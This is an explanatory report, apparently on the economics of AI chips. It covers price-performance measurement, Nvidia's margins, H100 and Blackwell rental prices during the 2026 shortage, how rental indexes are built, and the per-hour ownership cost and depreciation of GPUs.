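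Kenneth Flamm, one of Del Sozzo's co-authors, disputes the finding that prices kept falling so fast. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2020), he argues that a chip's price depends on its production cost as well as its speed. If a regression includes only speed, changes in other features can therefore look like a fall in price.

Flamm demonstrated the problem with ten million simulated chip sales. He set production costs so that the price of a chip with unchanged features fell by $10 between two periods. Regressions that included the necessary features estimated a fall of about $10, but one that included only speed estimated a fall of $75. The simulation shows how the bias can arise, but the size of the bias depends on the numbers Flamm chose.

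Flamm's own index compares list prices for Intel's desktop processors month by month, using detailed features of the chips. It shows prices falling markedly more slowly after 2004, somewhat faster from 2006, and by only a few percent a year from 2010 to 2014. Online retail prices, which he collected until 2010, follow a broadly similar pattern. He also points out that progress in manufacturing technology itself slowed. Intel introduced a new generation every two years until 2014, but the next one took almost five.

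Byrne and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. Their regression on technical features also shows a slowdown, but they reject it because it implies processors didn't improve at all from 2010 to 2013, even though they improved on SPEC's tests. They also argue that retail prices don't reflect discounts to large customers, and cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

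In Newswise's *New Study Suggests That Rapid Innovation in Semiconductors Provides Hope*, the researchers acknowledge a puzzle in their result. If processors became cheaper so quickly, the computers that contain them should have too, but official computer prices fell slowly. They suspect that the official figures have similar measurement problems.

The official index almost certainly understated the improvement after 2009, since new processors got faster without becoming more expensive. The size of the error is still disputed, and it can't be determined from list prices. List prices also aren't enough to tell whether Intel's margins changed, because hidden discounts would reduce the margin without changing the list price.

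A matched-model index would have the same problem with GPUs. One that followed only the H100 from 2023 to 2025 would show prices falling by about 7% a year, although by the end a buyer could get 2.3 times as much performance per dollar by switching to a GB300. Epoch AI's spending-weighted average avoids this problem because a newer chip raises the average as soon as customers buy it. But Epoch AI uses one fixed price for every chip except the H100, so its average would miss growing discounts on older models, as Intel's price lists may have done.

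### Price paid or production cost?

A company that buys from Nvidia pays the margin as well as the cost of making the chip. Aizcorbe argues that, for processors, the price including the markup is the right price for industries that use the chips but can mislead as a measure of the chip industry's own progress. An AI developer's budget for next year should therefore use Nvidia's selling price, while Google's budget for TPUs should use its procurement cost.

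Production cost is more useful for judging how much cheaper computation could become. Much of the margin is a transfer from the buyer to Nvidia that uses no silicon, memory or factory time. If competition reduced Nvidia's margin from 80% to 50%, compute per dollar would rise 2.5-fold, equal to two and a half years of progress at the recent rate. But a second gain of that size from margins alone would require Nvidia to sell its chips below production cost.

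Some of the margin has to remain to cover development costs. Williams reports that, according to Huang, Blackwell cost $10 billion to develop. Spread over the 4.5 to 5 million chips in Epoch AI's cost model, that is $2,000 to $2,200 per chip, or about 6% of the B200's price. Production and development together cost about $8,500 per chip, roughly a quarter of the selling price, before any allowance for risk or other expenses.

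Competition might also affect how fast chips improve, which the formula leaves out. A less profitable seller has less to spend on research, but rivals give it more reason to innovate. Intel's experience is mildly reassuring, since its chips improved faster in the late 1990s while its margin was falling. But its margin was still above 70%, so this doesn't show what would happen if Nvidia's fell to 30%.

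Nvidia's margin doesn't have to follow the same path as Intel's. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year and found that Nvidia's performance lead was narrowing, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market.

A long projection would ideally extend the trend in performance per dollar of production cost and make a separate assumption about margins. Public estimates of production cost cover too few chips for this, so forecasters have to use selling prices, and a long series reduces the error from changes in margins. Suppose Nvidia's margin had risen from 60% to 80% over the 18 years that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied. Performance per dollar of production cost would have grown by about 47% a year, compared with the 41% they measured for price-performance. If the same rise had taken place over three years, with the same underlying growth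 of 47%, price-performance would have grown by only 17% a year over that period.

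## What does scarcity do to GPU prices?

In October 2025 an H100 on a one-year contract rented for $1.70 an hour. By March 2026 the rent was $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The chip hadn't changed, so a dollar of rent bought 28% less computation:

1.70 ÷ 2.35 − 1 ≈ −28%

At 40% utilisation, FLOP per dollar fell from 8.4 × 10^17 to 6.1 × 10^17. Rents rose because customers wanted more chips than the cloud companies had. Nvidia's margin contributed little to the increase, because the cloud companies already owned the chips.

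### Why supply can't catch up quickly

The number of accelerators in use this year depends on memory factories, packaging lines and power connections that companies started building earlier. Higher rental prices can't speed up that construction much. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the GPU servers expected to ship by the end of 2030 will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity. In March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, a new order for a cluster of Blackwell chips would have taken until June or July to be ready, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

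If supply is fixed, the rent has to rise until enough customers cut back. The size of the rise depends on how sensitive they are to price:

new rent ÷ old rent = (new demand ÷ old demand)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Rent can rise by 38% even if demand, meaning the amount customers would rent at the old price, grows by much less. The increase also depends on elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which customers reduce their use when the rent rises by 1%. If demand grows by 10%, the rent rises by 10% when the elasticity is 1 and by 37% when it is 0.3. These elasticities are only illustrations.

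SemiAnalysis argues that customers are insensitive to price because AI tools are worth five to ten times what they cost. That estimate is based partly on the firm's own heavy use of the tools, and other customers may get less value from them. Customers can also switch to smaller models or postpone work, so demand could become more sensitive to price as GPU rents rise.

A shortage also changes how customers behave. SemiAnalysis found that renters with on-demand chips wouldn't give them up, and that AI labs were renewing their H100 contracts, some until 2028. Some renters sublet part of their clusters. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half were sold out. Cloud companies rushed to order hardware before prices rose, which tightened supply further.

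### Shortages that purchase prices don't show

When demand exceeds supply, a seller can raise its price until demand falls to match supply, or keep its price and make customers wait. Nvidia has often kept its price. According to Tom's Hardware, demand still exceeded supply in November 2026, but Nvidia kept to the prices in its existing orders, so a record of those prices would show no sign of the shortage.

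Waiting for delivery still raises the effective price of a chip. If compute per dollar grows by 49% a year, a dollar normally buys 22% more computing capacity after six months. A buyer who pays today's price for a chip that arrives in six months therefore pays 22% more than the trend would suggest at the time of delivery, and has no chip to use in the meantime.

Buyers who get chips at the steady price can profit from the shortage. Hashrate Index gives a median asking price of $68,035 per GPU for a new server with eight B300s, Nvidia's successor to the B200. In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rent, an owner who kept the chip busy would recover the asking price in less than nine months, before paying for electricity and the building. The same calculation for an H100 gives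 about 19 months, with an asking price of $40,555 and a rent of $2.95 an hour.

If anyone could buy a B300 server at the asking price and switch it on the next day, new owners would enter the rental market until rents fell. The short payback time suggests that many can't, because they lack an early delivery date or a data centre with enough power. It could also mean that buyers expect rents to fall soon. A purchase-price series doesn't measure these supply limits or buyers' expectations about rents.

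Resale prices are another sign of scarcity. Refurbished H100 servers had a median asking price of $30,750 per GPU, 76% of the asking price for new ones. Buyers of new servers probably paid less than the asking price. If a server sells for 38% more than its GPUs, as in the estimate that Epoch AI cites, the reference price of $26,000 per GPU implies about $35,900 per GPU for a new server. The refurbished asking price was only 14% lower, for a model that first shipped in 2022, although sellers may have accepted lower offers.

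Server makers can also raise their margins during a shortage. SemiAnalysis reports that they raised them sharply in 2023 and 2024, so a price series for the GPU alone greatly understates how much the price of a complete server rose.

Some cloud companies are moving towards prices that change with demand. Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands, publishes live prices for its spare capacity, auctions blocks of GPU time and is testing rebates for customers who release idle GPUs. A customer with an urgent job can then outbid others instead of waiting, so a shortage raises the price.

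### The H100's rent since 2023

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The table shows some of these prices and the FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation, calculated from the middle of the one-year range. The composite index combines several kinds of rental price.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract | FLOP per dollar, one-year |
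|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 | 4.8 × 10^17 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 | 6.1 × 10^17 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | 7.1 × 10^17 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 | 7.3 × 10^17 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | 8.4 × 10^17 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | 8.0 × 10^17 |
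| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 | 6.1 × 10^17 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 | 5.9 × 10^17 |

During the shortage of 2023, customers who committed to renting for a year paid less than half the composite price. Rents then fell for two years as cloud companies installed more GPUs and competed to keep them in use. Most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop further once Blackwell chips became common. But demand grew faster than expected, and by March 2026 the one-year rent had returned to its spring 2024 level.

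Epoch AI's reference purchase price for the H100 fell by only 13% between 2023 and 2025, while the one-year rent fell by 43% and the composite index by 57%. The H100's compute per dollar therefore rose by 15% for buyers, by 75% for renters on one-year contracts and 2.3-fold on the composite index.

The latest reading is $2.95 an hour for the week to 28 November 2026, from an index that EconoTimes doesn't name. At that rent, a dollar buys 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. The index seems to follow short-term rentals, so the fairest comparison is with the on-demand range of October 2025, which had a midpoint of $2.60. The rent had risen by about 13% from that midpoint in a year. The rise from the $1.70 contract would be 74%, but much of that would come from comparing two different kinds of rental.

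### How publishers build a rental index

Most GPU rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts, so an index publisher has to survey people about prices or use data from the smaller public market. For its one-year series, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and brokers each month and reports the middle half of their answers. It checks the results against recorded deals, including a few it arranged itself. Its prices for contracts of three months or more assume that the customer pays about a quarter in advance.

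This method covers the part of the market where large AI developers rent, but outsiders can't check the answers. SemiAnalysis also sells the detailed data and helps AI laboratories find GPUs, so its spring 2026 prediction that rents would probably keep rising calls for more caution than its price series.

Other publishers collect prices automatically. CF Benchmarks, which produces reference rates for financial products, uses on-demand prices from cloud companies and rental marketplaces. It excludes hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Google) and doesn't smooth its results over time. SemiAnalysis's composite index includes hyperscalers and gives them extra weight. It also filters out implausibly large price jumps, which protects it from errors but could delay the appearance of a real jump in the index.

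An index based on listings can misstate rental prices when chips sell out. Suppose one company rents out H100s at $2 an hour and another at $4, so the average is $3. If the cheaper company sells out and withdraws its listing, the average rises to $4 although neither company has changed its price. If the index keeps the old listing, the average stays at $3 although nobody can rent at $2. SemiAnalysis carries a missing price forward for a limited time and adjusts for companies that enter or leave its sample.

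On-demand prices are also slow to reflect scarcity, because cloud companies usually set a fixed price and change it only when too many chips are idle or none are left. In SemiAnalysis's data, the on-demand range for the H100 stayed at $2.20 to $3.00 from October 2025 to January 2026, and capacity sold out in February. Partly for this reason, the composite index fell by 1% between October and March while one-year rents rose by 38%. A forecaster using the composite would have concluded that compute per dollar was stable.

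Ornn, another index publisher, uses only completed rentals, which are better evidence than advertisements because someone paid the price. But when chips are scarce, few rentals may be completed, and those may not be typical. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports that an exchange operator plans to offer futures based on Ornn's index, which would let cloud companies and their customers fix a price in advance.

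Advertised GPU rental prices can differ greatly from the prices of completed rentals. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, put the H100 at $2.74 an hour. The median of 36 prices advertised that week was $3.53, which is 29% higher (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). That gap is comparable to the whole rise in rents that some indexes recorded that year.

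### Why quotes differ up to ninefold

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for as little as $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces and as much as $12.29 from hyperscalers. Google's list price worked out at about $11.06. At 40% utilisation, these prices give between 1.2 × 10^17 and 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

Part of the difference comes from the commitment that the customer makes. A one-year contract charges for every hour, including the hours when the chip is idle:

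cost per useful hour = contract rent ÷ share of hours used

In October 2025, a customer who rented a chip on contract for $1.70 an hour and used it 60% of the time paid about $2.83 per hour of use, almost the same as the composite price of $2.84. The contract would have saved money only for customers who used the chip more than about 60% of the time.

Other low prices are for interruptible capacity, which the cloud company can take back when it needs the chip. The customer then loses any work since the last save. If interruptions waste a fifth of the time, a rent of $2.00 becomes $2.50 per useful hour. S&P Global Energy publishes separate prices for interruptible and on-demand rentals for this reason. (The term "spot price" is ambiguous here. Cloud companies often use it for interruptible capacity, while traders use it for any short-term deal.)

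The rent for an H100 may also cover storage, technical support and the fast connections that link it to hundreds of others in a large cluster. Sarı (2026) warns in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* that listed rates don't separate these services from the GPU. The index also leaves out the terms that large customers negotiate. The highest list prices are therefore a poor guide to what an AI laboratory pays. The closest public match is the price of contracts lasting a year or more.

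### Rents in 2026

Published measures disagree about when rents rose in 2026 and by how much.

| Measure | Chip | Period in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | H100 | January to March | +32% |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | H100 | January to March | −1% |
| Ornn | H100 and B200 | January to first-quarter low | about −23% |
| Ornn | H100 | January to late October | +35% |
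| Ornn | B200 | January to late October | +120% |
| Ornn | H200 | January to late October | +160% |
| Silicon Data | H100 | January to August | from just under $2 to almost $3 |
| Unnamed index | B300 | Week to 28 November | −5.7% |

The Ornn figures come from an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports the changes up to late October, and a Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), reports the fall in the first quarter. Another Russian article, *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), gives the rents from Silicon Data, which publishes GPU price indexes.

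In the first quarter, Ornn's measure of prices for completed short-term rentals fell, while SemiAnalysis's contract prices rose by about a third. Customers may have been securing chips for the year ahead while some cheap short-term offers remained. But SemiAnalysis described on-demand capacity as sold out from February, which is hard to reconcile with falling short-term prices. The two companies may be tracking different suppliers.

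The indexes differ even more on the B200. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who follows Ornn's data, reports that the price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. If the first-quarter low was 23% below the January level, Ornn's January price can't have been much above $3. Silicon Data's January price was just under $5. The choice of index could therefore change the B200's compute per dollar by about two thirds, even with the same performance figure for the chip.

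Short-term spikes also vary between indexes. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unsigned guide to Silicon Data's index, reports that Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 in May and then fell, while Silicon Data's rose steadily, and that both ended the month near $2.63. Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* gives a lower peak of $2.94 for an Ornn-based price. An average over several months is safer to use than a single day's price.

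By late November, scarcity had reversed the usual advantage of newer chips in computation per dollar for renters. EconoTimes gives rents of $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200 and $9.52 for the B200. A B200 performs dense 16-bit operations about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 but cost 3.2 times as much to rent, so it gave roughly 30% less computation per dollar. For buyers, the B200 still offers 1.7 to 1.9 times as much computation per dollar as the H100.

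The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and probably rents for more because its memory is larger and faster. Memory may also explain part of the B200's rent, along with 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. A developer who can use neither advantage would have got more for their money from the H100, if one was available.

There were also signs that the shortage was easing. SpaceX, which has a large business renting out AI chips, cut its quotes for small, short-term Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis note described in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). The analyst firm New Street Research thought SpaceX was bringing small customers' prices closer to what large customers already paid. The rental index fits that explanation, since the old quotes were far above the going rates of $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85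 for the B300, and the new quotes were close to them.

SpaceX was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s that Anthropic, an AI developer, reportedly didn't plan to keep renting. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%* puts the asking rent at about $5, or 23% below that week's H200 rental price, with delivery in early 2027. A large customer would expect a discount, so the offer is only weak evidence that SpaceX expected rents to fall. Neither company had confirmed that Anthropic's contract would end.

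### The memory shortage

The rise in rents coincided with a severe shortage of memory chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, were four to five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Another SemiAnalysis article put the rise in memory prices at sixfold, and by summer Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported a tenfold rise for DRAM. These figures probably cover different products, but all are far larger than the rise in GPU rents.

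AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as the high-bandwidth memory inside the accelerator. One Chinese buyer's specification for a server with eight H200s requires at least 2,048 gigabytes of DRAM, almost twice the high-bandwidth memory on all eight GPUs. The specification is described in *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), which publishes prices for metals and now also for computing power. A price series that covers only the GPU would miss the part of the increase that comes from DRAM.

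Expensive memory also raised rents for existing GPUs. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the components. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres because the expected profit had become too small. Fewer new servers came onto the market and customers competed for the existing ones, so the owner of an H100 could charge more even though the chip's costs hadn't changed.

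Purchase prices respond to scarcity with a delay. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia told large customers to expect increases of more than 15% on servers shipping in early 2027. Another news outlet, The Information, put the figure at about 17%. Increases of that size would reduce the same server's performance per dollar by 13% to 15%, cancelling four to five months of progress at the recent rate. Customers who took delivery earlier would have paid the old prices, so the 2026 shortage would appear in purchase data only in 2027.

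Nvidia has responded by ordering much further ahead. In the three months to October 2026, it added $111 billion of the $390 billion in purchase commitments mentioned earlier. Tom's Hardware gives the schedule for the full $390 billion: $69 billion by the end of January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after and $26 billion later. The $203 billion is more than three times Nvidia's cost of revenue for the year to January 2026. Higher component prices account for part of that growth, but Nvidia is clearly planning to ship much more hardware.

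These orders could relieve the shortage in the long run, because a memory maker with a multi-year contract can build a new factory at less risk. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the company might also pay suppliers in advance to speed up their expansion. In the short run, though, Nvidia's orders leave less memory and packaging for its competitors. If demand fell, Nvidia would still have to pay for the parts and would have a strong reason to cut its prices. A forecaster who extends today's scarcity prices through 2028 is assuming that demand and prices won't fall in this way.

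### Scarcity created by export controls

American export controls limit which chips companies may sell to China, so they reduce compute per dollar there even when the rest of the world has enough chips. The H20, Nvidia's chip for that market, provides roughly 13 billion FLOP/s per dollar, about a third of what the H100 provides, because Nvidia reduced its speed by much more than its price.

Restricted chips sell at a premium. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an H100 server on offer in China for 3.4 million yuan. That is about $509,000 at 6.68 yuan to the dollar, the rate that IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026) used in November 2026. The Chinese price is 57% higher than the median asking price on Hashrate Index, $324,438. SMM cautions that a single quote isn't enough to represent the market, and the price may include taxes or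 a warranty.

Even at this premium, the H100 is the better buy for raw computation. SMM reports that a new H20 server sells for 2.4 million yuan, or 71% of the H100 server's price. If Nvidia charged no more for an H20 than for an H100, the H20 can have at most a third of the H100's speed. The H20 server would then deliver less than half as much computation per yuan as the H100 server. Buyers may still prefer the H20 for answering users' questions, because this work depends heavily on memory and the H20 has 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80.

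Rents in China don't show the same premium. In SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, the highest monthly rent for an eight-GPU H100 server works out to 15.1 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2.26. That is within the range SemiAnalysis reported in April for one-year contracts. At that rate, an owner who paid 3.4 million yuan for a server would need 39 months of rent to recover the price. The purchase quote may be unusually high, or buyers may be paying extra to control chips they might not be able to replace.

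The rent also understates the shortage, because some customers couldn't find chips at any listed price. In early September 2026, one customer offered 100,000 yuan a month per server for a three-month rental, well above the highest listed rent, but found no supplier. Scarcity affected some restricted chips much more than others. Rents for the H800, an earlier version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, fell by about 9% over roughly the same period.

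Export controls can also create a surplus elsewhere. CafeF reports that new American limits on shipments to several countries contributed to spare capacity in some markets, which may have put downward pressure on rents. A worldwide average price can therefore hide a shortage in one country and idle chips in another. At the prices quoted above, a forecast that applied the American asking price to a Chinese developer's budget would overestimate the number of H100 servers the developer could buy by 57%.

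## What does an hour of computation cost the owner?

A $26,000 H100 costs $0.74 an hour over four years of continuous use, or $0.49 over six. The chip is about a third of the owner's expense. With the server, network, building, financing, electricity and staff included, an hour costs about $2.12 over four years or $1.68 over six.

### The formula

ownership cost per hour = (yearly cost of equipment + yearly cost of building + electricity + staff and repairs) ÷ hours used per year

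Equipment means the chip plus its share of the server and network. Without finance, its yearly cost is the purchase price divided by the service life. But an owner who borrows also pays interest until the loan is repaid, and one who uses its own money gives up the return it could have earned elsewhere. The usual formula for equal yearly payments covers both cases:

yearly cost = price × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

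Here r is the yearly interest rate or required return, and n is the service life in years. At 10%, a $1,000 machine that lasts four years costs $315 a year, compared with $250 at 0%.

### An H100, step by step

An H100 needs a server to run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that complete servers for three earlier Nvidia chips cost 1.54 to 1.69 times as much as the chips alone. For the H100, they cite a cost breakdown that implies a factor of about 1.4, close to the 38% markup mentioned earlier. At a 38% markup, a complete server costs about $35,900 per GPU, including the GPU itself.

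Training also requires a network between servers. Cottier and colleagues assume that the network makes up 19% of a cluster's cost, which multiplies the server price by 1.23 and brings the equipment to $44,200 per GPU. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that smaller cloud companies may pay twice as much as the largest ones for the same Nvidia switch. Networking that costs 94% more raises the price of a whole cluster by about 10%.

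The building is harder to price. Huang's estimate for a one-gigawatt data centre leaves $20 a watt for everything except Nvidia's equipment. Feeley (2026) reports in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a figure of "15 billion a gigawatt", or $15 a watt. This probably covers the building and its power equipment but not the servers, although Feeley assumes it includes them. Nishball and colleagues put recent Nvidia servers alone at more than $37 a watt.

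Nvidia rates an eight-GPU H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. Cottier and colleagues estimate that cooling and power distribution add 25% in a typical data centre and 10% in those of the largest companies. With the 25% added, each H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts, and at $15 a watt its share of the building costs about $24,400. Alphabet's accounts suggest a similar amount. According to edgar.tools (2026), about 60% of Alphabet's technical infrastructure is servers and network equipment, and the rest is data-centre land, buildings and related assets. That ratio gives $29,500 for $44,200 of equipment, though it probably overstates the building's share because buildings stay on the books longer than servers.

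Buildings also last longer than servers. CFO Dive reports that Microsoft is extending the life it assumes for data centres from 15 to 25 years. The example uses 20 years.

For electricity, Cottier and colleagues multiply the rated power by the share that the hardware draws on average, which they estimate at 75% for GPUs, and by the overhead for cooling. At an assumed $0.08 per kilowatt-hour:

0.08 × 1.3 × 0.75 × 1.25 ≈ $0.10 an hour

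They leave out data-centre staff and maintenance. The example assumes that these cost 2% of the equipment price each year, or $0.10 an hour, and that finance costs 10%, the rate Nordhaus used.

| Cost per hour | Market prices, four years | Market prices, six years | Equipment at production cost, four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $0.74 | $0.49 | $0.09 |
| Rest of server, and network | $0.52 | $0.35 | $0.15 |
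| Building | $0.14 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Finance | $0.52 | $0.51 | $0.25 |
| Electricity | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Staff and repairs | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Total | $2.12 | $1.68 | $0.84 |
| FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation | 6.7 × 10^17 | 8.5 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^18 |

(Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

All these figures assume the chip is in use every hour of the year. If it is idle a fifth of the time, the owner has to recover all costs except electricity from the other 80% of the hours, and the hourly cost over four years rises from $2.12 to $2.62.

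### The chip at production cost

The last column of the table uses Raymond James's estimate of the chip's production cost, $3,320. Spread over four years, that is $0.09 an hour, slightly less than the electricity. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the H100 costs about $5,300 to make, which would be $0.15 an hour, still in the same range as the electricity.

For the equipment as a whole, the column uses Cottier and colleagues' estimate that Nvidia's H100 cluster design costs $8,665 per GPU to manufacture. At that price, an hour of computation costs the owner $0.84. Selling the chip at production cost would raise its price-performance almost eightfold, but selling all the equipment at production cost would raise the owner's FLOP per dollar only 2.5-fold, because the building, electricity and staff would cost as much as before.

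Electricity makes up 5% of the four-year cost at market prices and 12% at production cost. At market prices, an owner who pays twice as much for electricity therefore gets only about 5% less computation per dollar. Cottier and colleagues found that electricity averaged 9% of hardware and energy costs for the largest training runs, compared with 7% in this example. The building costs more than the electricity, and its cost also depends on power because it rises with the watts the building has to supply and cool. Including finance, the building and electricity together cost $0.42 an hour, a fifth of the total.

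### When rent differs from ownership cost

The one-year rent of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 just covered the six-year cost but was 20% below the four-year cost. By March 2026, the rent had risen to $2.35, which was 11% above the four-year cost and 40% above the six-year cost.

The owner of an existing chip still has reason to run it when the rent is below the full ownership cost, because the purchase price is already spent and switching the chip off saves only electricity and some labour, about $0.20 an hour in this example. But companies won't buy more chips if they expect such a low rent to last, so a rent between the running cost and the full cost is a sign that they have more chips than they would buy again at current prices. It is a weaker sign if chip prices have fallen since the purchase, because a new owner would have lower costs.

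When the rent is above the full cost, owners earn more than the 10% return in the calculation. If the rent stays that high, a shortage of chips or power is probably keeping new owners out.

A rent above average cost doesn't always mean scarcity, though, because owners expect the rent to fall as better chips arrive. A rent that starts at $2.35 and falls by 20% each year averages $1.73 over four years, below the four-year cost of $2.12. At that rate of decline, the owner would need a starting rent of about $2.80 to earn a 10% return. The $2.95 rent of late November 2026 is only slightly above this, and it seems to come from short-term rentals, in which the owner also bears the risk of idle hours. The strongest evidence of scarcity is that the H100's rent rose in a year when its age and the arrival of newer chips should have lowered it.

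Cloud companies also tend to require a return above 10%. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a typical project with GB300 chips earns 15.6% a year over five years. At that return, the H100 example costs $2.18 an hour over five years instead of $1.86.

They use the required return to calculate a minimum rent for Nvidia's Vera Rubin of $4.92 an hour per GPU. Below that, cloud companies wouldn't earn their usual return and wouldn't build. They base the maximum on what customers pay for 8-bit computation on a GB300, which is about $0.70 an hour for each thousand trillion operations per second. A Rubin GPU can do 17.5 thousand trillion 8-bit operations per second, so at $12.25 an hour it would be no better value than a GB300.

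The rent can be anywhere between the floor and the ceiling, and where it sits shows who benefits from the shortage. At $8.00 an hour, the cloud company earns 38% a year and its customers still get a better deal than they would by renting a GB300. If Nvidia raised its price, the floor would rise and more of that gain would go to Nvidia. The ceiling rises and falls with the rent of the GB300.

### How long does an accelerator last?

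A longer service life spreads the purchase price over more hours. In the H100 example, an hour costs $3.43 if the chip lasts two years, $2.55 if it lasts three and $1.68 if it lasts six. Epoch AI gives a range of three to six years, and going from three to six raises FLOP per dollar by about half.

The most visible evidence comes from company accounts, which spread the cost of servers over an assumed life as a yearly charge called depreciation. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects the assumed lives from recent annual reports, and DSHR's Blog (2025) quotes a press account of earlier changes to them.

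| Company | Assumed server life | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some servers | 4 to 5 in 2022; 5 to 6 in 2024; some back to 5 in 2025 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 6 in 2022 |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | 5 to 5.5 for most servers in 2025 |
| CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company | 6 years | 5 to 6 in 2023 |

Assumptions about how long servers last have large effects on profit. Amazon reduced its 2024 depreciation by $3.2 billion by extending the assumed life of its equipment to six years, then added $1.4 billion in 2025 by returning to five years for some of it, according to the filings in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon said it shortened the life because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its estimate on the same day and expected this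 to reduce its depreciation by about $2.9 billion that year.

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American mortgage crisis, argues that the real economic life of AI hardware is two to three years. He estimates that large cloud companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the hardware over four to six years, based on how long they have seen it last.

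Part of this dispute is about accounting. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, explains that under American rules, an asset's useful life is each company's own estimate of how long it will benefit from the asset, so a long estimate isn't fraud merely because a later one is shorter. Companies extended the lives of all their servers when many of these contained mostly ordinary processors, and she thinks the more serious criticism is that they didn't reconsider those estimates as GPUs made up more of their hardware. She expected companies using six-year lives to shorten them, as Amazon had.

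Critics also define obsolescence differently. One of them, Brightman, considers hardware obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, operating expenses and the cost of capital (Fortune, 2026). By that test, an H100 on a four-year schedule was already obsolete in October 2025, when it rented for $1.70 an hour. But the rent was still more than eight times the running cost, so the owner was better off continuing to use it. Brightman's test shows whether the purchase was profitable, but forecasting available computing power requires an estimate of how long the chip will keep working.

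Physical wear seems to matter less than competition from newer chips. Cottier and colleagues cite a training run on 384 Nvidia A100s that had one or two failures a week. Even with two failures a week and no repairs, the average chip would last 3.7 years, and Nvidia repairs or replaces many faulty chips under warranty. Usvyatsky notes that constant training can wear out a GPU faster than answering users' questions, and that better cooling can extend its life.

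Newer chips can make an older one uneconomic while it still works. In tests that Nishball and colleagues report, the best GB300 system produced about 17 times as much output per GPU as the best H100 system at 8-bit precision, while its ownership cost was only about 70% higher, so it gave about ten times as much output per dollar. If a data centre has no spare power, an owner who keeps an H100 may give up the profit a GB300 could earn in its place. Fortune (2025) reports that another critic, Jarc, put the true economic life of these chips at only one or two years, partly because Nvidia now releases new ones annually.

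The H100 has stayed useful for longer than the shortest estimates of a GPU's useful life. In late November 2026, when the oldest H100s were about four years old, the chip rented for $2.95 an hour. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rates as two or three years before. Zuckerberg said in October that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier, and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing off their full cost. Once they were written off, the remaining cost would be about $0.53 an hour for electricity, staff and the building, including the building's financing.

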